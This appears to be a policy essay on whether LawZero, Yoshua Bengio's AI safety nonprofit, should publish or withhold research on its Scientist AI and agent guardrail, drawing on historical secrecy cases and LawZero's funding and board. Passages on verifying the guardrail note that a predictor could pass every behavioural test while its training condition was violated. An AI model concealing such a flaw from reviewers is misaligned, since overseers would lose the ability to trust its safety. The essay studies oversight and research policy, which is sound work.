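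The formula also shows how much a delay helps. Withholding the labelling program for six months would halve the time lost, from 0.3 months to 0.15. Withholding the full method for six months would reduce the time lost only from 9 months to 7.5. This saves more time but still leaves most of the loss, so a team with a very important result would have to withhold it for years. The historical cases bear on whether researchers can do that.

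### Comparing the cost with an earlier guardrail

A release may also bring a guardrail into use sooner. Suppose a release has a 30% chance of getting companies to adopt a guardrail 12 months earlier, and the guardrail covers 40% of their agents and prevents a quarter of the serious incidents those agents would cause. The release would then be expected to prevent 0.3 × 12 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.36 months' worth of serious incidents.

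That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.3 months of agent progress in the small case, because it is a number of incidents rather than a length of time. To convert between them, the panel would need to know how much harm results when more capable agents arrive a month early. Someone who expects society to adapt easily might say almost none. Bengio would presumably say much more, since he told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong is unacceptable to him.

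It also matters whether the month of preparation is lost while agents are still unreliable assistants or just before they can design their own successors. Bengio described the guardrail partly as a way of gaining time, because it would reduce the risk from existing agents while LawZero develops its own. But a guardrail does not slow the development of stronger agents, and a company that trusts one might use agents for work it would otherwise have thought too dangerous. Bengio expects early demand to come from high-risk fields for a similar reason. So the guardrail could reduce the number of incidents per agent but increase the number of agents in use.

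Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when published research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and on whether people outside science would discover the knowledge anyway. They argue that AI researchers had borrowed too much from debates in computer security, where disclosing a software flaw often favours the defence because the software company can usually write a fix and send it to its users. They say nobody can assume the same of AI research.

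A company that builds an ordinary agent is not an attacker, but the same questions apply. LawZero's guardrail is the closest equivalent to a fix, but each company would have to choose to install it. Better training data would help agent builders whether or not they installed it. The case for openness is therefore weaker than in software security, and LawZero would need another reason to make it the default.

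The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), separated openness about safety techniques from openness about source code, science, data, capabilities and goals. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Openness about science and code worried him more, because it could make the race between developers so close that the winner would have no time for safety methods that caused a delay. His distinction is useful for a test of deceptive behaviour, but contextualisation counts as both safety and capabilities work, because it is meant to make the predictor safer by making it better at working out what is true.

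*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) proposes that governments and funders should influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce risk come before those that increase it. LawZero could decide such cases in the same way, by making the guardrail available to companies before it publishes the parts that would most help them train agents. The principle favours that order even when nobody can quantify the benefit, but it does not specify how long LawZero should wait if the guardrail is late.

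### What LawZero has done so far

LawZero has published most of its work. Its papers are public, including the non-technical overview of the Scientist AI and the formal safety argument, which it released on 2 July 2026 with a press announcement. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* then explained the labels, consequence invariance and the guardrail to general readers, and promised further posts on the Explainer and other components.

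LawZero's next important decision is how to release its contextualisation pipeline. Bengio said that LawZero planned to "put out" the pipeline, but he did not specify whether he meant working code, a description or processed data, or whether everyone would get it. LawZero does not appear to have released it yet.

LawZero also does not appear to have a public written policy on what it will release and what it will withhold. Its research page contains none. It may have internal rules, but outsiders cannot tell whether something missing from a paper is secret or unfinished. The contextualisation algorithm missing from the safety paper, for example, was probably unfinished.

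Because the papers are already public, the panel should also count only what a later release adds to them. A competent company can already read the requirements and start writing its own labelling software, so LawZero's version might save it only a few months. If the chance of use were 0.5, the lead time six months and the share of progress affected 0.1, the result would be 0.5 × 6 × 0.1 = 0.3 months, the same as in the first example.

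That share is still a guess, but LawZero is about to measure something close to it. It would be worth delaying the pipeline's release briefly to run the planned comparison of small models first and learn whether the labels make a model slightly better or much better. But comparing the whole method with an ordinary model would not show what the labels do alone, so LawZero would also need to train a model with the labels and the usual next-word objective. An agent builder would probably try that combination first.

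### Persuading companies and checking the safety claim

All of this is in tension with LawZero's need to convince others to fund a full-scale system and to let outsiders check that the system is as safe as LawZero claims.

LawZero has not yet given the working demonstration meant to persuade funders. It plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional magazine article.

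A company considering the guardrail could test it while LawZero kept the code, objective and training details private. The company could send LawZero a few thousand records of its own agents' actions, including some it knew were harmful, and see how many of the harmful actions the guardrail caught and how often it blocked harmless ones. This would be more convincing than a published score, because LawZero could not have trained the guardrail to pass that particular test.

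A private test would do less to get the company's attention, because confidential briefings create no public pressure. Bengio thinks the leading companies have less attention to spare than money. He wants to give them enough evidence to take notice, but he also expects public concern to put pressure on them, both directly and through governments.

LawZero could publish the guardrail's results without publishing the method. Agent builders would still learn that the method works, and possibly how well. LawZero might report only that its models were more honest and no less capable, leaving out the size of any gain. But a large gain would be its best argument for a company to switch, and a paper that leaves out its most impressive number is harder to trust.

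Outsiders can check only part of the safety claim from the published paper. They can check the mathematics, which limits the danger to C × R. The researchers argue that both numbers are small but have not measured them on a trained system. If C were a billion in the earlier example, instead of 1,000, the limit would be 1, which rules out nothing. To judge whether C is small, a reviewer would have to know how the training works.

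Bengio and colleagues say that their formal version of consequence invariance is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour. The condition concerns how training changes the predictor, so a predictor could pass every available test even if engineers had violated the condition by choosing that predictor for its effects after release. The researchers hope to write an objective that has the property by definition. A reviewer would then need to read the objective, confirm that the code follows it, and check how the engineers chose between saved versions. They would also need to inspect the data, because the safety argument assumes that nobody has selected the observations to steer the predictor towards harm.

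Some of the parts that reviewers most need to see would also be among the most helpful to agent builders. LawZero could share these parts with reviewers without publishing them. For example, a university group could sign an agreement, take the code and train one of the small models itself. Bengio says academic organisations already train models of this size. Repeating the training would be a much better check than reading records that LawZero had selected.

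Advocates of open research would not consider this enough. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* argues that researchers need a model's data, code, saved versions, evaluations and training process to assess claims about its safety, and that trust depends on independent people being able to examine the evidence. Ai2 is a research institute that releases open models, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But a private group of reviewers can only try the checks it thinks of. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* analysed more than 250 publications that depended on access to models' weights and found seven kinds of use, a variety that a handful of reviewers is unlikely to match.

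LawZero also wants governments to require companies to convince independent scientists that their systems are safe. If LawZero picked all of its own reviewers and kept their evidence confidential, companies could ask for the same treatment. It would be better for a government institute to choose the reviewers and publish their conclusions, including any disagreements, along with a list of what they had and had not seen.

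Private access and delayed publication could meet most of both needs for the guardrail. Companies could test it on their own cases, and reviewers could repeat the training on a small scale. LawZero could publish its theorems and the evaluations that give agent builders little to design for. It would withhold the complete objective, the code and the training details at least until it had measured the gain in capability and had a guardrail to offer. This would sacrifice some speed and scrutiny, and it would not contain ideas that are already public.

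The same arrangement would not work for the agent that LawZero wants to build afterwards. A company that trained it at full scale would need the objective, the data pipeline, the code and everything LawZero had learned about large training runs. If that company were a frontier developer, LawZero would have to give its most useful secrets to one of the organisations it had most reason to keep them from.

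## What withholding research has achieved in AI and other sciences

Scientists in several fields have tried to withhold results, for periods from a few weeks to the length of a war. It is usually possible to find out whether a result stayed secret, but much harder to find out whether the secrecy reduced harm, because a result can stay secret for years without any effect on harm, and a short delay is occasionally enough to reduce it.

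### Uranium and graphite

The strongest candidate for a case where withholding research worked is in nuclear physics. In early 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus could split when a neutron hit it. If each split released several new neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to keep their neutron measurements private so that Germany would not see them.

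Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a Secret* (1976) describes an attempt to withhold research on uranium fission. In March 1939, Szilard's group and Enrico Fermi's group sent their results to a journal but asked the editor to hold them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris declined to join them and kept publishing. The American groups gave up and their papers appeared in April, so the secret lasted about a month. Also in April, the French team reported about 3.5 new neutrons per fission, and physicists in Germany alerted their government to the military uses of uranium.

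The second attempt to withhold fission research was more successful. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium. Graphite was a cheap candidate, and in 1940 measurements at Columbia University showed that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to work. Szilard wanted to keep this result secret. Fermi disliked the idea but gave way when the university's dean sided with Szilard. Journal editors also began sending papers on uranium to a committee of physicists, which asked authors to delay the sensitive ones. The graphite result stayed secret until 1945, when the American government described its reactors.

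In January 1941, Walther Bothe tested graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor, probably because his sample contained impurities. Germany instead relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway that saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked. If Fermi had published his graphite measurements, Bothe would have had a reason to check his sample.

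People who have studied the German programme disagree about how much this mattered. Hans Bethe, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, argued in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that Bothe's mistake played a large role. The historian Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), gives more weight to cost, arguing that German army officials knew purer graphite might work but chose heavy water because it looked cheaper. Germany also decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build a bomb. The research stayed secret, which probably removed a chance for Germany to correct an error, but nobody can show that the secrecy delayed a German bomb, because Germany never came close to building one.

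Withholding fission research also drew attention to it. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

### GPT-2

OpenAI had far more potential imitators when it withheld a language model called GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February and gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for withholding it. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. The case still indicates how long a withheld model stays out of other people's reach, although OpenAI's concern was misuse rather than capability spillover.

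At first OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2. In May it switched to a staged release, as MIT Technology Review reported that August. In a staged release, a developer publishes in steps and leaves time between them to watch for harm. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the steps: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November.

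OpenAI used the nine months to study the model with four outside research groups. It gave them the model under a legal agreement, let them query the larger versions through a secure interface, or both. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was, on a scale up to 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the next larger version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The last increase was much smaller than the one before it, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

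Meanwhile, other people were copying the model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported in August that the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had publicly released a full-sized version. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with no funding, copied the model and announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

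Soon after OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argue that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that it was not. The students had never worked on language modelling. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and kept most of its settings. They estimated that training would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, and Google supplied computing. OpenAI had not explained exactly how it filtered its training data, and the students could not get an answer when they asked, but their model still predicted most test texts about as well as the original.

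The public therefore couldn't get the full-sized model for about six months. OpenAI withheld its own copy for more than two months after that, partly to complete what it saw as a test case for staged release. By then other developers had released larger models.

After OpenAI withheld the training data, Gokaslan and Cohen built a public substitute, OpenWebText, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that it was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on the website Hugging Face in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February. Gokaslan thought it had become a standard because OpenAI never released the original, an effect that OpenAI probably did not intend. If LawZero withholds its data pipeline, somebody may similarly write a replacement that becomes the standard,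 and LawZero would have no say in what that replacement leaves out.

The delay probably did not prevent much harm. Solaiman and colleagues watched online forums where people organise disinformation and found minimal evidence of misuse. Some people discussed misusing GPT-2, apparently because of the press coverage, but they showed little technical skill and the talk had declined by mid-May. The researchers could not observe what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. In November, OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse, although the Brown copy had been available for more than two months. This suggests that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, more than it suggests that withholding the model kept people safe.

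The stronger argument for OpenAI's decision to withhold its model is that it gave researchers time and changed some people's habits. Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar caution with their own models. Critics called the original decision a publicity stunt. It does seem to have drawn attention to the model, and the researchers' own account of the forums supports part of that criticism.

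Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic. Clark's view is that people who forecast AI harms may be right about what will happen but have a poor record on when, at what scale and how severely. LawZero would need these estimates to decide how long to withhold something. Willison also notes that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $20 by then, compared with the Brown students' estimate of about $50,000. If computing costs are what prevent others from reproducing withheld work, withholding it becomes less effective every year, even without a leak.

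A developer that releases a model in stages may not get to choose the time between them. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before it released the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days, and that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or years.

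### How long a commercial secret lasts

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning, and that the model's accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It withheld the details of the training method and hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

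On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its model R1 and a paper describing the method. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems whose answers a program could check. This raised the accuracy of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71.0% on a well-known American maths competition. The finished R1 did about as well as o1 on the same test.

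The 130 days are a useful but rough measure of lead time. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, so it had started on the problem before o1 came out. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have made catching up easier. This case has no bearing on whether secrecy reduces harm, because OpenAI was trying to keep customers.

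OpenAI may also have had the idea to itself for longer than a count from the announcement suggests. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which later reporting linked to o1. If OpenAI already had the main result then, it kept its advantage for about 14 months, ten of them before the announcement. Rivals could read the rumours during those ten months, but with o1 they could see a working product, and OpenAI publicly stated which two things to increase. The date LawZero announces a large gain may therefore matter more than the date it publishes the code.

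Estimates also put open models months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Nearly all the leading Chinese models had open weights and the American ones were closed, so this is also a rough estimate of how far open models trail. In October 2025, Epoch had compared open-weight models directly with the best models and estimated an average lag of about three months. The two estimates differ partly because Epoch compared different groups of models.

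The two figures make it hard to believe that a method which clearly improves a leading model would stay exclusive for several years, though neither measures how long a single secret lasts. An open developer may know how a closed model works but lack the chips to match it, or may match its scores by training on its answers without learning how it works.

Some large laboratories have tightened their rules anyway. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required more people to approve papers before publication. Six months is longer than DeepSeek took to match o1, so a paper could lose much of its commercial value before the embargo ends. Such embargoes also make LawZero wait for its rivals' papers while they can read LawZero's promptly.

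### Keeping a whole research programme private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, withheld research more broadly. It studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. At the time, most AI researchers posted their papers online as soon as they finished them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's decision the most extreme reaction to worries about misuse that Axios had seen.

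MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that would make a system's thinking easier to understand. Its executive director, Nate Soares, could not tell in advance whether success would also make AI more capable, and used two examples to explain why. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. It makes errors visible but does not speed up any computation, so its inventor has no reason to hide it. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. Soares thought a theory of alignment might resemble either one, and that it could take a long time to find out which.

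In LawZero's work, consequence invariance resembles interval arithmetic, since it restricts training to make the model more trustworthy and offers little to someone who only wants a stronger one. Contextualisation is closer to probability theory, because it might change how developers in general think about training data.

MIRI's other reasons for the policy mostly concerned its own researchers' work. Soares wrote that researchers who expected to publish were avoiding whole areas of thought, because an idea there might help people build more capable AI. They said they thought more freely in closed meetings. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers later. He also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to the public took time and helped almost nobody. He accepted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems,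 which he considered a real drawback.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing".

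MIRI's judgement was about the research, and it did not blame the secrecy. Ambitious research often fails in public too, and privacy may have helped people work. But it also denied outside critics the chance to find a flaw in the theory early. Other researchers learned little about why the approach had failed, so they could repeat the same mistakes. MIRI does seem to have kept its results private, since no important result from those years is known to have leaked. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of those results would have helped agent builders, so it is unknown whether the policy prevented harm.

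MIRI could adopt this policy because it was not trying to persuade anyone at the time. Soares wrote that its work was "simply and only" aimed at research progress, and left outreach to others. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* later put policy and communications ahead of research, because MIRI had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time and had found the public more receptive than it expected. LawZero wants to do research and persuade companies at the same time, so withholding its research would make persuasion harder, a drawback MIRI had chosen to ignore in 2018.

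Conjecture, an AI company that Connor Leahy went on to lead, wrote down much more detailed rules. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) was meant to stop its alignment research from helping others build more powerful AI. It sorts every project into one of three levels:

- Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and a written list records who they are.
- Members of a specified group, such as the company or another safety organisation, may know about a private project.
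- Anyone may know about a public project.

Staff may start any technical project as a secret, and the coordinator, initially Leahy, needs a good reason to refuse. A private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including a senior manager, loses their job.

The company kept these lists short because the risk of a leak grows with each person who knows. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is about 21%.

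Conjecture also treated some facts about its own choices as dangerous. Under the policy, an employee who revealed that the company used a particular published technique to train networks faster would be leaking a secret, because competitors would learn which of many published ideas was worth their time.

There is no good evidence on how well the policy worked. Conjecture planned to review it every quarter, but it does not appear to have published a record of what it withheld, how often information leaked, or how much the rules slowed its research. The document is useful to LawZero only as a model for its procedures.

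### Redacting a paper and agreeing not to build

In 2011, two teams of virologists altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, so a version that spread easily between humans could cause a deadly pandemic.

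On 20 December 2011, a US government biosecurity board advised both journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The full methods would go only to people who needed them, such as scientists watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds. But nobody had a working system for deciding who those people were and sending them the details. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March, the US board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

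*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, about four and a half months after the original advice, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about six months after it. The attempt to withhold the methods had failed, but the delay left time for other action. Flu researchers paused this type of experiment, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year, and the American government introduced a policy for reviewing similar research before it reached a journal.

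Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause an outbreak. That is reassuring about the papers, but it doesn't show that the delay helped, because the methods have been public since 2012. The clearest lesson for LawZero is that if it wants to show its training objective only to reviewers, it should choose them and sign the agreements before it has a finished paper and a journal eager to publish it.

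Biologists have argued against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Many of these molecules could exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), by Adamala and 37 colleagues, warned that a mirror bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could eat it. The paper recommended that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work.

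The group asked scientists not to build mirror cells, but it did not try to hide the idea. It published its reasons along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some members had a stake in the research continuing, including Kate Adamala, who had worked towards a mirror cell herself and stopped. Molecular biologists had set a precedent in 1974 when they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA.

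No one is known to have built a mirror bacterium since, but this is weak evidence of success, because the scientists themselves thought it was at least a decade away. They also agree more about not building the final organism than about restricting the steps towards it, since one of those steps, making mirror-image proteins, could lead to long-lasting medicines. The restraint will be tested if someone comes within one step of building the organism.

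### Four conditions

The cases differ in how many others could do the same work, how easily they could rediscover the result, how far researchers agreed to withhold it, and whether the news that it worked was the main clue to reproducing it.

| Case | Capable rivals | Rediscovery | Agreement to withhold | Clue in the news of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutrons, 1939 | Several laboratories | Easy | Failed in Paris | Large |
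| Graphite, 1940 | Very few | Possible, but Bothe got it wrong | Strong among American physicists | Large, but the news stayed secret too |
| GPT-2 | Many | Cheap | Partial | Small, as the method was largely public |
| o1 | Several companies | A few months | None | Large |
| MIRI | Few working on the same ideas | Probably hard | Inside MIRI | Unknown |
| Conjecture | Many | Unknown | Inside the company | Large enough for a rule against revealing it |
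| H5N1 | Specialist laboratories | Moderately hard | Divided | Substantial |
| Mirror bacteria | Few so far | Very hard | Broad on the final organism | None yet |

This is a way to organise a few well-known cases, and nobody has tested it as a theory. The list also leaves out any secret that historians never discovered. Still, the two uranium cases are worth comparing because they involved the same field and many of the same people. In 1939, one laboratory's refusal was enough to end the secrecy. In 1940, the war had cut off most communication with Germany, and American physicists largely agreed to secrecy. They hid both the measurement and the fact that graphite worked.

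World-model research is hard to withhold effectively because it has many potential rivals. Thousands of groups can train a small language model on labelled data, though only a few companies could train LawZero's full system at the largest scale. GPT-2 remained unavailable to the public for only six months, at a time when far fewer people worked on language models.

How easily others could rediscover withheld work depends on which part is withheld. Source labels are easy to think of, and related work is already public. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each page's web address in front of its text during training. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched one trained normally, using 33% less data. LawZero's labels would separate claims from facts, which these do not, but an engineer could get from one idea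 to the other fairly quickly. The training objective would take longer to rediscover, because someone with only the published outline would still have to find out how to make it work in a large network. This condition therefore partly holds.

There is little agreement in AI about withholding research. LawZero competes for attention with companies that sell agents and with groups such as AMI Labs that want better world models for their own purposes. Even some people who worry about AI think most safety research barely affects the speed of progress. The mirror bacteria case shows that scientists can agree to give up a goal when hardly anyone expects to profit from it soon. Companies already earn money from agents, so an agreement to withhold anything that improves them would be much harder to reach and keep.

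A competitor that learns source labels work has most of what it needs to copy them. Knowing that the training objective works is a smaller part of what it would need to copy that. But LawZero cannot keep positive results quiet for long, since it needs them to persuade companies and funders. Most companies can ignore Bengio's forecast of a gain in capability, but a convincing experiment would be harder to ignore.

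None of the four conditions clearly holds for world-model research. Two are partly met, but only for the training objective and the details of large training runs: these are somewhat hard to rediscover, and news of a result would reveal only part of how to reproduce it. Withholding the labels would probably give a lead of months. The lead could be longer for the objective, since few other groups seem to be working on anything like it, but a public demonstration would give other groups a reason to start.

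Withholding a method achieves less when rivals would soon find it themselves. In the earlier publication calculation, nobody else would find the full training method for 36 months, so releasing it would advance agents by nine months. If rivals would need only four months, as with o1, releasing it would advance agents by 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1 month, which is the most that withholding it could prevent. Four months of secrecy might still help if LawZero had a guardrail ready and used the time to get companies to install it, but if the guardrail were still a year away, rivals would have the method long before companies could install the guardrail.

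## Nonprofit ownership and who pays for the computing

If LawZero keeps a method unpublished, others can still try to buy it. Whether they succeed depends on who controls the organisation and how badly it needs money. LawZero (2025) said at its launch that it had chosen to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Its largest source of money by far is now a commitment from two governments.

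### What nonprofit status changes

Unlike a company, a nonprofit has no shareholders to receive its profits or vote out directors who turn down a profitable deal. It can charge for its products and pay good salaries, but it must spend whatever is left on its own work. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this rule the "nondistribution constraint" in 1980. He argued that people who cannot easily judge what they are paying for have more reason to trust a nonprofit than a company, because a nonprofit's managers cannot pocket the money they save by cheating. Few buyers can judge whether an AI model is safe, so the argument fits LawZero fairly well.

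A nonprofit also has a stated purpose that its directors must serve. Suppose a company offers LawZero $500 million for exclusive use of its training method, which it plans to use to build agents without the harm check. If LawZero were a startup, its investors would expect a share of that money and might replace directors who refused it. LawZero's directors can refuse without answering to anyone for the lost profit.

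They could also accept if they decided that $500 million would pay for a safe agent, and that this would do more good than the sale would do harm. A broad purpose would allow that argument. LawZero says it is committed to developing AI as a global public good, which could equally justify giving the method to everybody or keeping it from agent builders.

A lab's nonprofit status does not stop outsiders from using the work it publishes. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, when its researchers helped publish the paper on RLHF, and any company could use the idea.

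Staff can also leave and take what they know with them, as several senior OpenAI researchers did before founding Anthropic in 2021. A nonprofit may lose people more easily than a startup does because it has no shares to offer them.

### LawZero's board and backers

LawZero named six directors in January (LawZero, 2026). The chair is Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. The others are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; John Rose, who used to run Rolls-Royce; Valérie Pisano, who runs the Mila research institute; and Bengio. LawZero also set up a Global Advisory Council, whose first member was Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, had joined one of the two bodies by September.

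The board and council are supposed to oversee LawZero's strategy and keep it to its mission, but the January announcement does not specify which decisions need the board's approval or whether the council can block anything. A published rule requiring, for example, five of the six directors to approve any exclusive licence would reassure outsiders more than the word "nonprofit" does. According to the announcement, the two bodies are also meant to guide fundraising and the plan for computing, so the people who might have to refuse a bad deal are also responsible for finding the money.

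Two of LawZero's six directors have close ties to Mila, the Montréal institute where LawZero began, though LawZero calls its board independent. Bengio founded Mila and Pisano runs it. LawZero describes Mila as its "operating partner" and has its office on the second floor of Mila's headquarters. Being close to Mila's researchers helps LawZero with hiring and with getting criticism of its work. It probably also makes secrets harder to keep, because people who share a building talk to each other.

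LawZero's first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Gates Foundation added a grant in August 2025 for safety benchmarks and algorithms, according to LawZero (2025). By September 2026 the list also included NVIDIA, whose chips most agent builders use. Donors get no share of any profit and no vote on the board, but they can decline to give again.

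### How much money LawZero has

Press reports give several different totals for LawZero's funding, mostly because they use different dates and currencies.

| Date | Figure | What it probably covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | US$30 million | Donations at launch |
| June 2025 | "$40 million" | The same donations in Canadian dollars |
| August 2025 | More than US$35 million | All donations so far |
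| April 2026 | About US$35 million | All donations so far |
| September 2026 | Up to C$300 million | Promised by Canada and Germany |

The US$30 million figure appears in PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*, which took it from the Guardian. Be Giant gives $40 million for the same launch without naming the currency. At that month's exchange rate of about 1.37 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, US$30 million was about C$41 million, so the two figures very likely describe the same money.

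The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reported that donations to LawZero had risen to more than US$35 million. Eight months later, Wiblin told Bengio that he had seen a figure of about $100 million online. Bengio replied that philanthropy had provided about US$35 million and that LawZero was negotiating with governments for much more. Unless Bengio was rounding heavily, donations had hardly grown since the previous summer.

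Canada promised to support LawZero before anyone named an amount. In The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, a LawZero vice-president could not yet say how much it wanted from the federal government or in total. The September commitment set an amount, or at least an upper limit. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, which it converts to more than C$160 million. These add up to slightly more than C$300 million, so the total was probably rounded or converted at a different exchange rate.

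The commitment is worth more than US$200 million, about six times what LawZero had raised from donors. If the governments pay all of it, they will have provided well over four-fifths of the money LawZero has ever received. Losing either government's support would now be a serious problem for LawZero, which could previously manage the loss of a single donor.

### The bill for a full-scale model

Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars are enough for a proof of concept, but he told 80,000 Hours that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions.

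The government money may not last long. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, expected about 100 within a year and eventually well over 300. If each employee cost C$250,000 a year (an invented figure), 100 would cost C$25 million a year and 300 would cost C$75 million. At the larger size, staff alone would use up C$300 million in four years, and the same money also has to help pay for the computing centre LawZero plans to set up with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C.

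LawZero could earn part of the money it needs. Patriquin says a team is developing products to sell but has not decided what they will be. The first would be the guardrail. Catherine Saine, the vice-president who runs operations, also imagines working with companies such as Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, to build LawZero's core method into their systems. She thinks LawZero might eventually have a completely new model that competes with ChatGPT and Claude.

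These plans carry different risks of spillover. LawZero could sell a guardrail without revealing its method, but a partner that built the method into its own models could keep using the most valuable parts after the partnership ended. If LawZero sold its own general model, it would compete directly with the companies whose race it wanted to avoid and face the same pressure to release new versions quickly.

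Ramadori told Patriquin that LawZero would celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought its product. This is easier to believe from a nonprofit, because no investor would lose money. But LawZero would still have to pay several hundred staff and fund a computing centre, so its managers would have to find new income or dismiss people. That pressure could make LawZero reluctant to turn down revenue, even though nobody owns it.

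### How OpenAI paid for its computing

OpenAI faced the same problem and solved it by taking on investors. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced it as a nonprofit in December 2015. They said that having no duty to make a profit would let it concentrate on benefiting humanity, and that backers had committed $1 billion. It received much less than that, and OpenAI later said that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing.

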